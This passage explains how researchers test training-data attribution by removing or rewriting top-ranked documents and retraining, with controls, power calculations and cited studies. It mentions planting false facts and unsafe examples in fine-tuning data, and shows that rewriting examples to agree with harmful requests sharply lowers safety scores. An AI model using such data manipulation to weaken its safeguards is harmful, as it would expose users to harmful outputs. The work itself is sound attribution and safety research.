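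Even with retraining, it is difficult to show that a single document is a real cause. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) found that every method it tested agreed much less with retraining when only one training example was removed. On a small GPT-2 task with 1,024 examples, *LoRIF* measured the effects of 50 individual removals with 50 pairs of seeds, and its scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with those effects. A document that passes the tests that use less compute is a good candidate for a removal test, preferably as part of a group.

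## Removing the top documents and retraining

A removal test deletes the top-ranked documents from the training data, trains the model again and measures how far the completion's probability falls. Separate runs delete control documents instead, because a new model would differ from the old one even if the top-ranked documents had done nothing. For a large pretrained model, this usually means working with a smaller proxy, a late branch or the fine-tuning stage. The steps are the same in each case:

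1. Save the ranking, and decide which documents count as top-ranked before training anything.
2. Choose one outcome measure. For the shutdown query, it could be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of an agreeing answer.
3. Choose the removal sizes, such as the top 10, 50 and 250 documents.
4. Search for near-duplicates of the chosen documents, and either remove them too or record how many remain.
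5. Train several models on all the data, with new seeds.
6. Train as many models without the top-ranked documents, and as many without each group of control documents. Put replacement text in the gaps, as in a branched run.
7. Compare the average outcomes.

The first two steps make false positives less likely. Someone who tries three versions of the list and four outcome measures makes 12 comparisons. If these were independent and the documents had no effect, there would still be a 46 percent chance that at least one comparison passed a 5 percent significance test.

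Researchers can test a ranking by removing different numbers of top-ranked documents. If the ranking is right, removing more of them should have a larger effect. Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 and 100 texts, between 0.1 and 0.6 percent of their training set. The effect of removing a larger group is easier to detect, but a positive result is then weaker evidence about any one document.

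If a passage has near-duplicates in the training data, deleting only the ranked copy shows the effect of losing that copy. To learn the effect of losing the text altogether, we have to delete the near-duplicates too. Either test is reasonable, but we need to treat near-duplicates the same way in the control groups and delete about the same number of tokens.

The models in the fifth step are needed because the original model is a poor baseline. People usually investigate an output because it is striking, and the original model may have produced it partly because of its random seed. If so, new models would assign the output a lower probability on average, even when trained on every document.

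### What each control rules out

The table shows invented results for removing 50 documents at a time. Each figure is the average change in the outcome measure, in nats, compared with models trained on all the data.

| Documents removed | Change |
|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −0.30 |
| Random | −0.02 |
| Random, with the same topic and length | −0.12 |
| Top of a BM25 search | −0.20 |
| Bottom of the ranking | +0.15 |

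Removing 50 random documents measures the effect of losing any 50 documents, which here accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.30. It is best to draw a new random set for each run, since a single set might happen to contain an important document.

Removing random documents with the same topic and length tests whether removing any similar text would have had the same effect. If the top-ranked documents are mostly stories about machines, the controls should be other stories about machines. In this example, removing the controls has an effect of 0.12, so more than a third of the original effect comes from the kind of text rather than from the particular documents ranked at the top.

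Removing BM25's top documents tests whether shared words are enough to find the causes. If this had also lowered the outcome by 0.30, the documents ranked highest by influence might still be causes, but the influence scores would have added nothing to a text search. The two lists may overlap, so it helps to report how many documents they share.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of comparison on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, the researchers removed each method's top-ranked training examples and retrained ten times. Removing the 400 that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5 percent of the data, lowered the similarity between the model's representations of the image and the caption by 0.36. As a control, they removed the 400 most similar examples, which lowered it by 0.11, so a simple search for lookalikes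 achieved less than a third of TRAK's effect. Removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

The documents at the bottom of the ranking have the most negative scores, so removing them should make the completion more likely. This control detects rankings in which the documents have large effects but the scores give the wrong direction. If removing the bottom 50 had also lowered the outcome by 0.30, the sign of the score would not predict the direction of the effect. The code that Ruis and colleagues found at both ends of their rankings would be a good candidate for this check.

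A full set of controls at one removal size takes six groups of runs, including the models trained on all the data. If that is too many, the most useful comparison is usually between removing the top-ranked documents and removing other documents with the same topic and length.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome between seeds and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting δ at 5 percent significance, each arm of the comparison (for example, the runs without the top-ranked documents) needs about

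n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

runs. The 1.96 sets the rate of false positives at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80 percent. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy.

If σ is 0.05 nats, detecting an effect of 0.02 nats takes about 98 runs per arm, or 196 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.10 nats takes about 4 per arm. The formula assumes we know σ. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same few runs, needs 6 per arm for the larger effect.

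The scores predicted effects of about 0.02 for single documents on the binary search query. To detect an effect that size, testing each of the top ten against one shared baseline would take 11 arms of 98 runs, or 1,078 runs. Tightening the significance level to 0.5 percent, to allow for ten tests, would raise the total above 1,800.

The effect of removing all ten documents together is much easier to detect. If each contributes 0.02 and the effects add up, the group's effect is 0.20, and the formula gives a single run per arm. In practice we need several runs to estimate the noise, but five or six is still far fewer than the 98 needed for one document. The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so testing ten equally influential documents together takes a hundredth as many runs as testing one. Removal tests can therefore often show whether a group of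 documents has a real effect, but they can seldom do so for a single document.

The passage about safe objectives for AI agents had a score of 0.126. If that score is right and σ is 0.05, the effect would be easy to detect. But the log-probability of a whole paragraph may vary far more than that between seeds. If σ is 0.5, detecting even an effect of 0.10 takes 392 runs per arm.

σ should therefore come from a pilot. Six models trained on all the data give only a rough estimate, since the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured value. At the upper end, the test would need six times as many runs as planned.

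Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the noise. If runs with the same seed have outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, comparing them in pairs halves the number of runs needed. The correlation will be higher if each replacement document takes the place of a removed one, so that the other documents stay in the same order. But in a long training run, small differences may grow until the shared seed no longer helps.

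### Removal tests on classifiers

Early removal tests mostly checked whether a classifier's answer changed after removing training examples and retraining. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, a method that follows the training run using a handful of checkpoints, and tested it this way. The researchers chose 100 test examples that models from five seeds all classified correctly. For each example and attribution method, they removed sets of top-ranked training examples, in up to six sizes, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the retrained models got the answer wrong on average.

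That is 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 retrainings per method for each dataset. To avoid running all of them, the researchers started with the smallest group and stopped once the answer changed. They reported the share of test examples whose answer changed after removing at most k training examples. Removing the examples picked by SOURCE changed more answers than removing those picked by the other methods on three image datasets and one text dataset.

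The stopping rule means that noise can change the answer at any of several removals. Suppose a test example is so close to the boundary between two classes that removing irrelevant data changes the three-seed answer 5 percent of the time. Over six independent removals, the chance of at least one change is 26 percent. A control must go through the same procedure to have the same chance of a random change. The control in this experiment did, and it was matched by class, since it removed random training examples of the same class as the test example.

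Checking whether the model's answer changes after retraining is easy to understand but discards information. A drop in the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. For a language model, measuring the change in log-probability avoids this problem.

### Removing planted falsehoods from a language model

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested removal on language models that had learned false facts. They took training examples about 20 entities and replaced the right answer with the same wrong one in half of them. For example, a prompt about the origin of caciocavallo cheese had the answer "Canada" instead of "Italy". They also added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

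The fine-tuned models sometimes applied the falsehood to new prompts, for example by naming Canada as the country where Pietro Ferrero died. Jiao and colleagues took as queries the prompts that produced the planted answer in all five attempts. They removed the ten highest-ranked examples per entity, fine-tuned again and measured how often the models still gave the false answer. The table shows the results as percentages. They did not run DataInf or EK-FAC on the largest model.

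| Method used to choose the examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| RepSim | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| DataInf | 15.5 | 19.4 | – |
| EK-FAC | 15.5 | 14.8 | – |

The planted false answer became much rarer in every case, but it is hard to say how much of the drop the removals caused. The original rate was 100 percent only because the researchers chose prompts that had produced the false answer. Across all the held-out prompts, Pythia-1B gave it 9.1 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 43.6 percent, so some of the chosen prompts may have produced it by chance. Fine-tuning again on the same data, with nothing removed, might also have lowered the rate.

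Another reason to suspect this is that the set-up implies about 62 planted examples per entity on average, so removing ten leaves at least 52. It would be surprising if so many falsehoods had so little effect. The table has no row for random removals, which would show how much of the fall comes from retraining alone.

Comparing the methods is more informative, because they all share this problem. BM25 did worse than LESS, gradient cosine and EK-FAC on every model where the researchers ran them. However, the five runs behind each figure repeat only the answering of prompts, not the training. They therefore don't measure seed noise, and the gap between 12.4 and 12.7 percent on Pythia-1B is too small to interpret.

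The largest gap, on Llama-3.1-8B, is hard to explain. Gradient cosine and RepSim found the planted examples equally well, with 62.6 and 62.5 percent of them in the top 50. But the false answer returned 1.0 percent of the time after removing gradient cosine's top documents and 20.2 percent after removing RepSim's. Gradient cosine may have ranked the most influential planted examples in its top ten, or the lower rate may be due to the random seed used in retraining. Retraining a few more times with different seeds would show which explanation is right.

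A second experiment gives some idea of the noise. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and fine-tuned again. GPT-4o then judged how often harmful prompts succeeded. On the JailbreakBench prompts, the rate for Pythia-1B was 38.7 percent with all the data and 33.3 percent with only the harmless examples.

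LESS had ranked the JailbreakBench examples in the training data essentially perfectly, but the rate rose to 42.0 percent after its top 30 examples were removed. With the other three methods, it rose to between 44.7 and 48.0 percent. Removing unsafe examples should not make a model less safe, so differences of several percentage points in this experiment are probably noise. On another set of prompts, ToxicChat, the same procedure with LESS lowered the rate from 9.3 to 5.3 percent, close to the 4.7 percent for harmless data alone. That looks like a success, but it would be more convincing with several seeds.

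Jiao and colleagues also removed examples of true facts, with results similar to those of the FTRACE-TREX retraining described earlier. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 ranked 86.6 percent of the examples supporting each fact in its top 50, while LESS ranked only 3.6 percent there. Yet removing LESS's top ten examples reduced accuracy more. The retrained model answered correctly 29.3 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent after removing BM25's top ten.

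### Predicting what random removals do

A removal test requires training new models for every query. Another approach is to train many models on random parts of the data and use the same models for all the queries. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They then recorded how confidently each network classified each test image.

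They then fitted a datamodel for each test image, which is a formula that predicts this output from the list of training images a network saw. Theirs was a weighted sum. If a network trains on the subset S, the prediction is

g(S) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the images i in S

plus a constant. They chose the weights to minimise the squared prediction error, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Each weight then estimates how much the output changes when that image is in the training set, averaged over random choices of the rest.

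Training these networks took only about a week on eight A100 GPUs because each needed just 17 seconds on one GPU. Retraining that many times isn't feasible for a language model that takes weeks to train. But training on subsets can also test influence scores from any source. If the scores are right, the sum of the scores of the documents in a subset should predict how a model trained on that subset behaves.

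Park and colleagues turned this into the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Draw about 100 random subsets of the training data, often half of it each.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the documents in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the averaged outputs.
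5. Repeat the last two steps for many queries, using the same models, and average the correlations.

The model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 is small enough that we can retrain it on every possible half of its training data. The query is again the number 5, and the influence scores for its log-probability are −0.75, −0.50, −0.25 and 1.50. The table leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

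| Numbers kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 1.25 | 1 | −1.125 | 3 |
| 2 and 10 | 1.00 | 2 | −0.500 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.75 | 3 | −0.125 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.75 | 4 | −3.125 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.00 | 5 | −4.500 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.25 | 6 | −6.125 | 6 |

Two of the ranks are off by 2, so the squared differences add up to 8. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35), or 0.77. The correlation is high because the scores correctly predict that keeping the 10 matters most, but they reverse the order of the three subsets that contain the 10.

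Real scores are usually lower. Zhu and Cangelosi tested influence functions on four image datasets, using 100 random halves of the training data and 2,000 test images for each, and found average scores between 0.43 and 0.50.

Part of the shortfall can come from seed noise in the retrained models. Suppose the true average outputs of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.05, and so do the outputs of single runs on the same subset. With one run per subset, half the variance is noise, and a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.42. With five runs, it would appear as about 0.55. Several methods also scored higher in the SOURCE experiments when more models were trained per subset.

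*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise. It starts with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, where the noise is easier to separate out, and then converts the result to a rank correlation, assuming the two quantities are jointly Gaussian. Such a correction matters when comparing scores from papers that trained different numbers of models per subset.

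### A good average and a bad top ten

A method can have a high LDS even if it ranks some documents in the wrong order. In the four-number example, suppose a faulty method swaps the scores of the 1 and the 3. Removing the 1 improves the prediction more than removing the 3, so the method now ranks those two in the wrong order. But its LDS is still 0.77, because the swap corrects the order of the subsets with the 10 and reverses the order of the subsets without it.

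The problem is worse in a large dataset, because a random half contains thousands of documents and the top ten contribute little to the sum. Suppose 10,000 documents each change the log-probability by 0.005, half of them upwards and half downwards, and a method scores all of these perfectly. It also gives a score of 0.05 to ten documents that have no effect at all. Those ten fill the top of the ranking, with scores ten times as high as any real cause. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs is still about 0.95:

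√(10,000 × 0.005² / (10,000 × 0.005² + 10 × 0.05²)) = √(0.25/0.275) ≈ 0.95

The ten false causes increase the variance of the predicted sums by only a tenth, so they barely affect the result of a test on random halves, even though they make up the entire top ten.

Two useful rankings of the same training data can differ greatly. Park and colleagues describe TRAK as comparable to datamodels in predicting retrained outputs. But on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.26 for the training images to which the datamodel gave any weight. The correlation with the datamodel's scores was 0.03 for influence functions and −0.03 for random scores.

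Averaging over queries also hides errors. An LDS of 0.5 could mean 0.5 for every query, or 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the rest. A user with one query needs the figure for that query, or at least for others like it. So the LDS works well for choosing between attribution methods but poorly for deciding whether a particular document belongs at the top of a particular list.

Ilyas and colleagues checked the ends of their rankings by removing between 10 and 1,280 training images for each test image. They chose these images from the top of the datamodel's ranking, from the bottom, or by three other methods. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. These figures pool all the group sizes, so they partly reflect that removing 1,280 images usually has a larger effect than removing 10. But they show that the datamodels remained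 accurate for groups very unlike a random half of the training set.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the rankings to look for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make the classifier get a test image wrong. They retrained without the top 10 images, then without the top 20, the top 40 and so on. From the results they estimated the group size at which the answer would change, and added 20 percent to be safe. For a fifth of the 300 test images they studied, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough. With the best of the other methods, it took more than 600. When they retrained without the groups estimated from datamodels, the classifier got the test image wrong in over 90 percent of cases.

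This way of choosing removal sizes would also suit language models. Doubling the size each time covers a wide range in few steps, and most of the retraining is used to test removing groups near the size that matters.

### Splitting a group that passes

If removing 16 top-ranked documents lowers the completion's log-probability by 0.20 more than removing matched controls does, the group contains at least one cause, but it may contain only one. The result would be the same whether each document had an effect of 0.0125 or one had an effect of 0.20 and the other 15 had none.

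The next step is to split the group into two halves and remove each separately. If one document is responsible, removing the half that contains it will produce the full 0.20 effect, and removing the other half will produce none. Splitting the half that contains the document again, and repeating this, isolates the document after four rounds. Each arm needs only a few runs because the effect stays the same size throughout.

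If the effect is spread evenly, each half of the group has an effect of 0.10. With a seed standard deviation of 0.05, detecting this takes about 4 runs per arm, by the earlier formula. A quarter of the group has an effect of 0.05 and takes 16 runs per arm, and a pair of documents has an effect of 0.025 and takes 63. Most people would stop before testing pairs, so their results would only support conclusions about groups of four or eight documents.

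The half with the larger measured effect will often be ahead partly by chance, so each round should use new seeds, including for the models trained on all the data.

The effects of removing each half separately need not add up to the effect of removing both. Suppose removing documents A and B together lowers the completion's log-probability by 1 nat. If both teach the model the same fact and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing. If the model needs both because each states half of an argument, removing either one lowers the log-probability by the full nat.

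In both cases, a method that divides the credit equally gives each document a score of 0.5, and removing the pair raises the loss by 1 nat. Neither the scores nor removing the whole group can distinguish the cases. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) likewise says of the LDS that different relations between subsets and outputs can produce identical individual scores, and so identical sums. Removing each half of the group separately does distinguish the cases. If the halves have much smaller effects than the whole group, the documents can probably replace each other, and if each half has nearly the full effect, they probably work together.

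When the effects roughly add up, random splits are more efficient than repeated halving. Each run removes a random half of the 16 documents, and a regression estimates the effect of each one, as in a datamodel restricted to the group. Every run therefore helps estimate all 16 effects. With 196 runs, each document is missing from about 98 and present in about 98, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.02 for each of the 16. Testing the documents one at a time against a shared baseline would take 98 runs for the baseline and 98 for each document, or 1,666 in total.

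Even if none of the 16 documents had an effect, we would expect an average of 0.8 of them to pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. A document that passes should be tested on its own in a new set of runs before anyone calls it a cause.

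## When removing the top documents changes little

Suppose removing the ten documents ranked highest for the shutdown refusal lowers its log-probability by 0.01 nats, about as much as removing ten random documents. The ranking may have been noise. But we would see the same result if other documents taught the model the same thing, if the experiment was too small to detect a real effect, or if deletion was the wrong way to find out what these documents do. Further experiments should turn out differently under each explanation.

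### Checking that the test could have found an effect

A weak test should be ruled out first, because checking for one takes no new runs. Suppose the ten scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.20 nats and each arm has 16 runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05, the 95 percent interval around the measured drop of 0.01 goes from about −0.025 to 0.045. The predicted drop is far outside this interval, so removing these documents does not have the predicted effect.

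If the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval goes from −0.34 to 0.36. It includes both zero and 0.20, so the result is not evidence against the ranking.

A positive control checks the rest of the procedure. The researcher adds a few documents that should certainly matter, such as transcripts of the refusal itself, and trains models with and without them. If even these make no difference, the code that removes documents may be faulty, or the model may have learned the behaviour before the checkpoint where the runs start.

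### When other documents fill the gap

An invented curve shows how replacement can hide a real cause. Suppose n documents state a fact, and the model gives the right answer with probability

p(n) = n / (n + 2)

The first few documents make a big difference and later ones add little. The table starts from 40 documents. Its last column gives the effect of removing one document times the number removed, which is what accurate leave-one-out effects would add up to.

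| Documents removed | Documents left | Probability of the answer | Actual drop, nats | Sum of single effects, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.951 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.938 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.909 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.037 |
| 38 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.64 | 0.046 |

Removing ten documents causes a drop of only 0.016 nats, although the model learned the fact from documents exactly like them. With a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across seeds, detecting that drop would take about 160 runs per arm. Removing 38 documents causes a drop of 0.64 nats, which could be detected with a few runs. That is 14 times the sum of the effects of removing each document alone. The sum underestimates the drop because each of those effects is for removing one document while the other 39 remain.

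Two experiments can distinguish this case from noise. One is to keep removing documents of the same kind. If the top-ranked documents are irrelevant, removing others like them should also have no effect, but if they are redundant, the probability of the answer should fall steeply as these documents run out. The other is to remove all 40 and put the top ten back. On this curve, that raises the probability of the answer from 0 to 0.83, whereas putting back ten irrelevant documents would leave it at 0.

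Both experiments require finding the other 30 documents. Near-duplicate and BM25 searches will catch those with similar wording. Rescoring the corpus with the retrained model may find more, because each remaining document now has a larger effect. After ten removals, removing one more raises the loss by 0.0022 nats instead of 0.0012.

A large effect from removing all 40 doesn't show that the ranking ordered them well. On this curve, any ten would have as large an effect as the top ten. To show that it did, the researcher would have to put back ten other documents that state the fact and find a smaller effect than from putting back the top ten. Similar redundancy may also have lowered recall in CATT, where up to 50 documents stated the same fact.

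### Why the effects of single documents do not add up

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that adding up the effects of removing individual examples can mislead even in linear regression, where we can calculate every effect exactly. They studied how to find the k training examples whose joint removal changes a chosen output most. The usual method scores every example once and takes the top k, which assumes that the joint effect is the sum of the individual effects.

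One way for this to fail is amplification. If a dataset contains c copies of an example, then removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for the example depends on that example's own label. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.01, the ratio is 11, close to the 10 that addition predicts. With a leverage of 0.09, it is 91. A cluster of unusual, similar examples can therefore have low individual scores and a very large joint effect.

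The opposite failure is cancellation, in which removing two examples changes the output less than removing one of them. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training numbers, which are 1, 4, 4 and 7, and the query is 4. Removing the 1 raises the mean to 5, and removing the 7 lowers it to 3, so each removal raises the query's loss by 0.5. Removing both leaves the mean at 4 and the loss at zero. A removal test on the pair would show no effect, although each number has one. Splitting the group and testing the parts, as one would after a positive result, would reveal these effects.

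Hu and colleagues also studied an adaptive method, which removes the most influential example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples and repeats. On a regression task about concrete, a classification task and a small neural network trained on MNIST, the groups it found were more influential than those found by one-pass scoring at every group size they tried. They proved that in linear regression the method finds the best pair in cases of cancellation, provided the most influential single example belongs to that pair. It can still miss a cluster of copies if a different example has the largest effect on its own, because it never reverses its first choice.

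Refitting after every removal is impractical for a large language model, but one or two rounds may be feasible in fine-tuning. Someone who has already retrained without the top ten documents can use that model to begin the second round.

The problem also affects how researchers evaluate attribution methods. Hu and colleagues question whether a high linear datamodeling score reflects better attribution or just a closer fit to the assumption that effects add up. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work and *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* by Patel and colleagues (2026) for the point that leave-one-out effects tend to miss the effects of groups.

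Similar examples also cause trouble when researchers use influence scores to choose training data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes small networks trained only on the 500 to 5,000 images with the best individual scores. On two image datasets, these networks did worse than networks trained on random images. The paper's explanation is that choosing images this way can leave out whole classes, and the remaining images can't train a good classifier.

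### Facts that outlast their obvious sources

*Rewriting History* shows that replacement also happens with real facts. The researchers used early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They chose facts that a model had just learned, meaning that it got them wrong at every earlier checkpoint and right for a long stretch afterwards. They then went back one checkpoint, replaced documents in the next stretch of training data and trained through it again, five times for each condition.

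In one condition, researchers replaced every document that named both entities in a chosen fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that named either entity, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

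The documents naming only one entity evidently helped the models answer. The researchers suggest that models may connect two entities through a chain of documents, learn from pairs with similar internal representations, or draw on documents from before the checkpoint. Those earlier documents can't be enough on their own, because the models had still trained on them when the facts disappeared.

The two conditions also differ in size. Replacing documents that named both entities affected 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the data, while replacing those that named either affected 17.3 to 43.7 percent. Accuracy on other facts stayed stable, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, but replacing so many documents at once gives little evidence about which of them mattered.

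In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved documents naming both entities from the following stretch of training into the current one. The models then learned more of the associated facts early, though not all of them. These documents can therefore teach a fact even when removing them doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

For science questions that don't reduce to a pair of entities, the researchers used BM25 to find the 1,000 best-matching documents per question and replaced them. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the SciQ benchmark from 89.8 to 48.3 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for the baseline. Replacing 2,000 documents per question made little further difference in exploratory runs. The second thousand matches therefore don't seem to explain why accuracy stayed above the baseline, and the remaining support probably came from documents that BM25 ranks low.

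One such source could be text in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a way to isolate its effect. The researchers remove from a Persian corpus either the sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact, or every sentence that names the subject. They then test whether the model can still recall the fact in Persian from English text. To separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text, they also make a control corpus by removing random sentences that mention no relevant entity.

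In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) blocked far more of the ways a model could learn a fact by replacing the names of people, places and other entities throughout the training corpus with numbered placeholders. They trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this corpus. Without a supporting text, the models answered factual questions with close to chance accuracy, even though the software had missed 10 to 13 percent of the names.

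This looks like the steep end of the invented curve, but Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the questions. A question about where a numbered person was born doesn't identify anyone, so the models could hardly have answered it no matter what they had learned. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence about replacement than the experiments in *Rewriting History*.

A model can also still recall a fact after the top documents are removed because the answer is easy to guess. Sindlinger and colleagues found that their models still recalled many facts after filtering, and they point to *From Data to Knowledge* by Christoph and colleagues (2025), where models recalled some facts without any matching document that named both entities. Christoph and colleagues attribute this partly to some answers being likely anyway and partly to transfer from related facts. A removal test therefore needs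 a baseline for guessing, such as the most common answer for that relation.

### Changing the text instead of deleting it

If deletion is the wrong intervention, changing the same documents in another way should have an effect. In an early example, Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For half of the test images, they could cause a misclassification by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or by mislabelling only 35. A wrong label removes an image's support for the right answer and adds support for a wrong one.

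Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in language models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on the same 64,000 instruction-response pairs. They then used EK-FAC to score each pair by its estimated effect on the log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 separate questions.

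For each model, they took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. Each set made up 2.5 percent of the data. They also drew random sets of the same size. They then fine-tuned the original model again after making one of four changes to a set:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in the loss
- replacing their responses with abstentions, drawn from 80 stock sentences
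- replacing their responses with agreement to answer, drawn from 20 stock sentences.

The instructions and the order of the data stayed the same when the responses changed.

If the scores predict the effects of retraining, deleting the highest-scoring examples should make abstention rarer, and doubling their weight should make it more common. The lowest-scoring examples should have the opposite effects. Neither pattern appeared reliably. The effects were unstable during training, showed little advantage over random examples, and were sometimes the opposite of those predicted. There was also no consistent relation between the size of the change and its effect when other weights, or sets of 800 and 3,200 examples, were tried.

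Luo and colleagues saw a much clearer effect when they replaced responses with abstentions. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
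| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, rewriting the selected examples raised abstention by at least 4 points more than rewriting random ones. The exception was the lowest-scoring set for Gemma3-4B, which raised it by only 1.8 points more. Rewriting examples to include agreement to answer lowered abstention, and the drop was larger for the selected examples than for random ones. Both effects generally grew with the number of examples rewritten.

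The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples reduced the share of justified abstentions from 77.0 to 67.7 percent. But the change was not a general habit of refusing. The gains were largest on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which together made up most of the 300 queries. On questions that lacked context, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples had no consistent advantage over random rewriting.

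### Which examples were worth rewriting

On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues compared influence scores with other ways to choose the 1,600 examples, including TRAK, gradient dot product, gradient cosine, gradient length and the model's loss on the example. Late in training, the examples chosen by influence had the largest effects in both directions, while the effects of most other selections stayed much closer to those of random examples.

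The strongest alternative to influence selection used a direction in the model's internal activity that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The researchers chose the examples furthest along this direction. Writing agreement into these examples reduced abstention about as much as writing it into the influence-selected ones, and reduced it further early in training. Writing abstentions into them had a much smaller effect, probably because many already contained an abstention.

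They repeated the main experiment with OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests, using refusals and agreement as the replacement responses. The table shows scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher means safer. With no change to the data, the model scored 79.2 on the harmful requests in WildJailbreak and 84.1 on HarmBench.

| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, highest-scoring | WildJailbreak, lowest-scoring | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, highest-scoring | HarmBench, lowest-scoring | HarmBench, random |
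|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals written in | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Agreement written in | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Weight doubled | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Deleted | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

Rewriting examples again had a far larger effect than deleting or doubling them. The choice of examples mattered less consistently than it did for abstention, and deleting random examples lowered both scores more than deleting the highest-scoring ones. On WildJailbreak, writing agreement into random examples harmed performance almost as much as writing it into the highest-scoring ones, so most of that effect came from the new responses. Writing refusals into the highest-scoring examples also lowered the score on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, from 51.6 to 25.2.

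### A good place to intervene is not yet a cause

These results are evidence that the scores were not pure noise, since a purely noisy ranking would have chosen examples no better than random ones. But a rewritten example pushes the weights in a new direction, so the results don't show that the selected examples had originally caused the models' abstention and that deletion had missed this effect.

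Suppose an example's original response has no effect on the log-probability of abstaining, but a rewritten response to the same instruction raises it by 0.05 nats. Deleting the example would leave the log-probability unchanged, so the increase from rewriting it is due entirely to the new response.

Luo and colleagues say the same about their method. Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so they caution that rewriting "should not be interpreted as a finite realization of the local influence prediction". They use the scores only to decide which examples to rewrite.

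Several of their results suggest that the instructions mattered more than the original responses. Many of the selected instructions were unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Replacing any reply to such a question with an abstention gives an example close to the behaviour the benchmark tests. Examples from both ends of the ranking also worked, although their scores had opposite signs. When the researchers replaced the responses with abstentions, ranking by the absolute value of the score did about as well. Examples chosen with OLMo2-1B's ranking also generally worked better than randomly chosen ones for the other three models.

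If the instructions explain the result, a simpler method might find them too. The comparison did not include a text search such as BM25, so searching for unanswerable questions might have worked as well.

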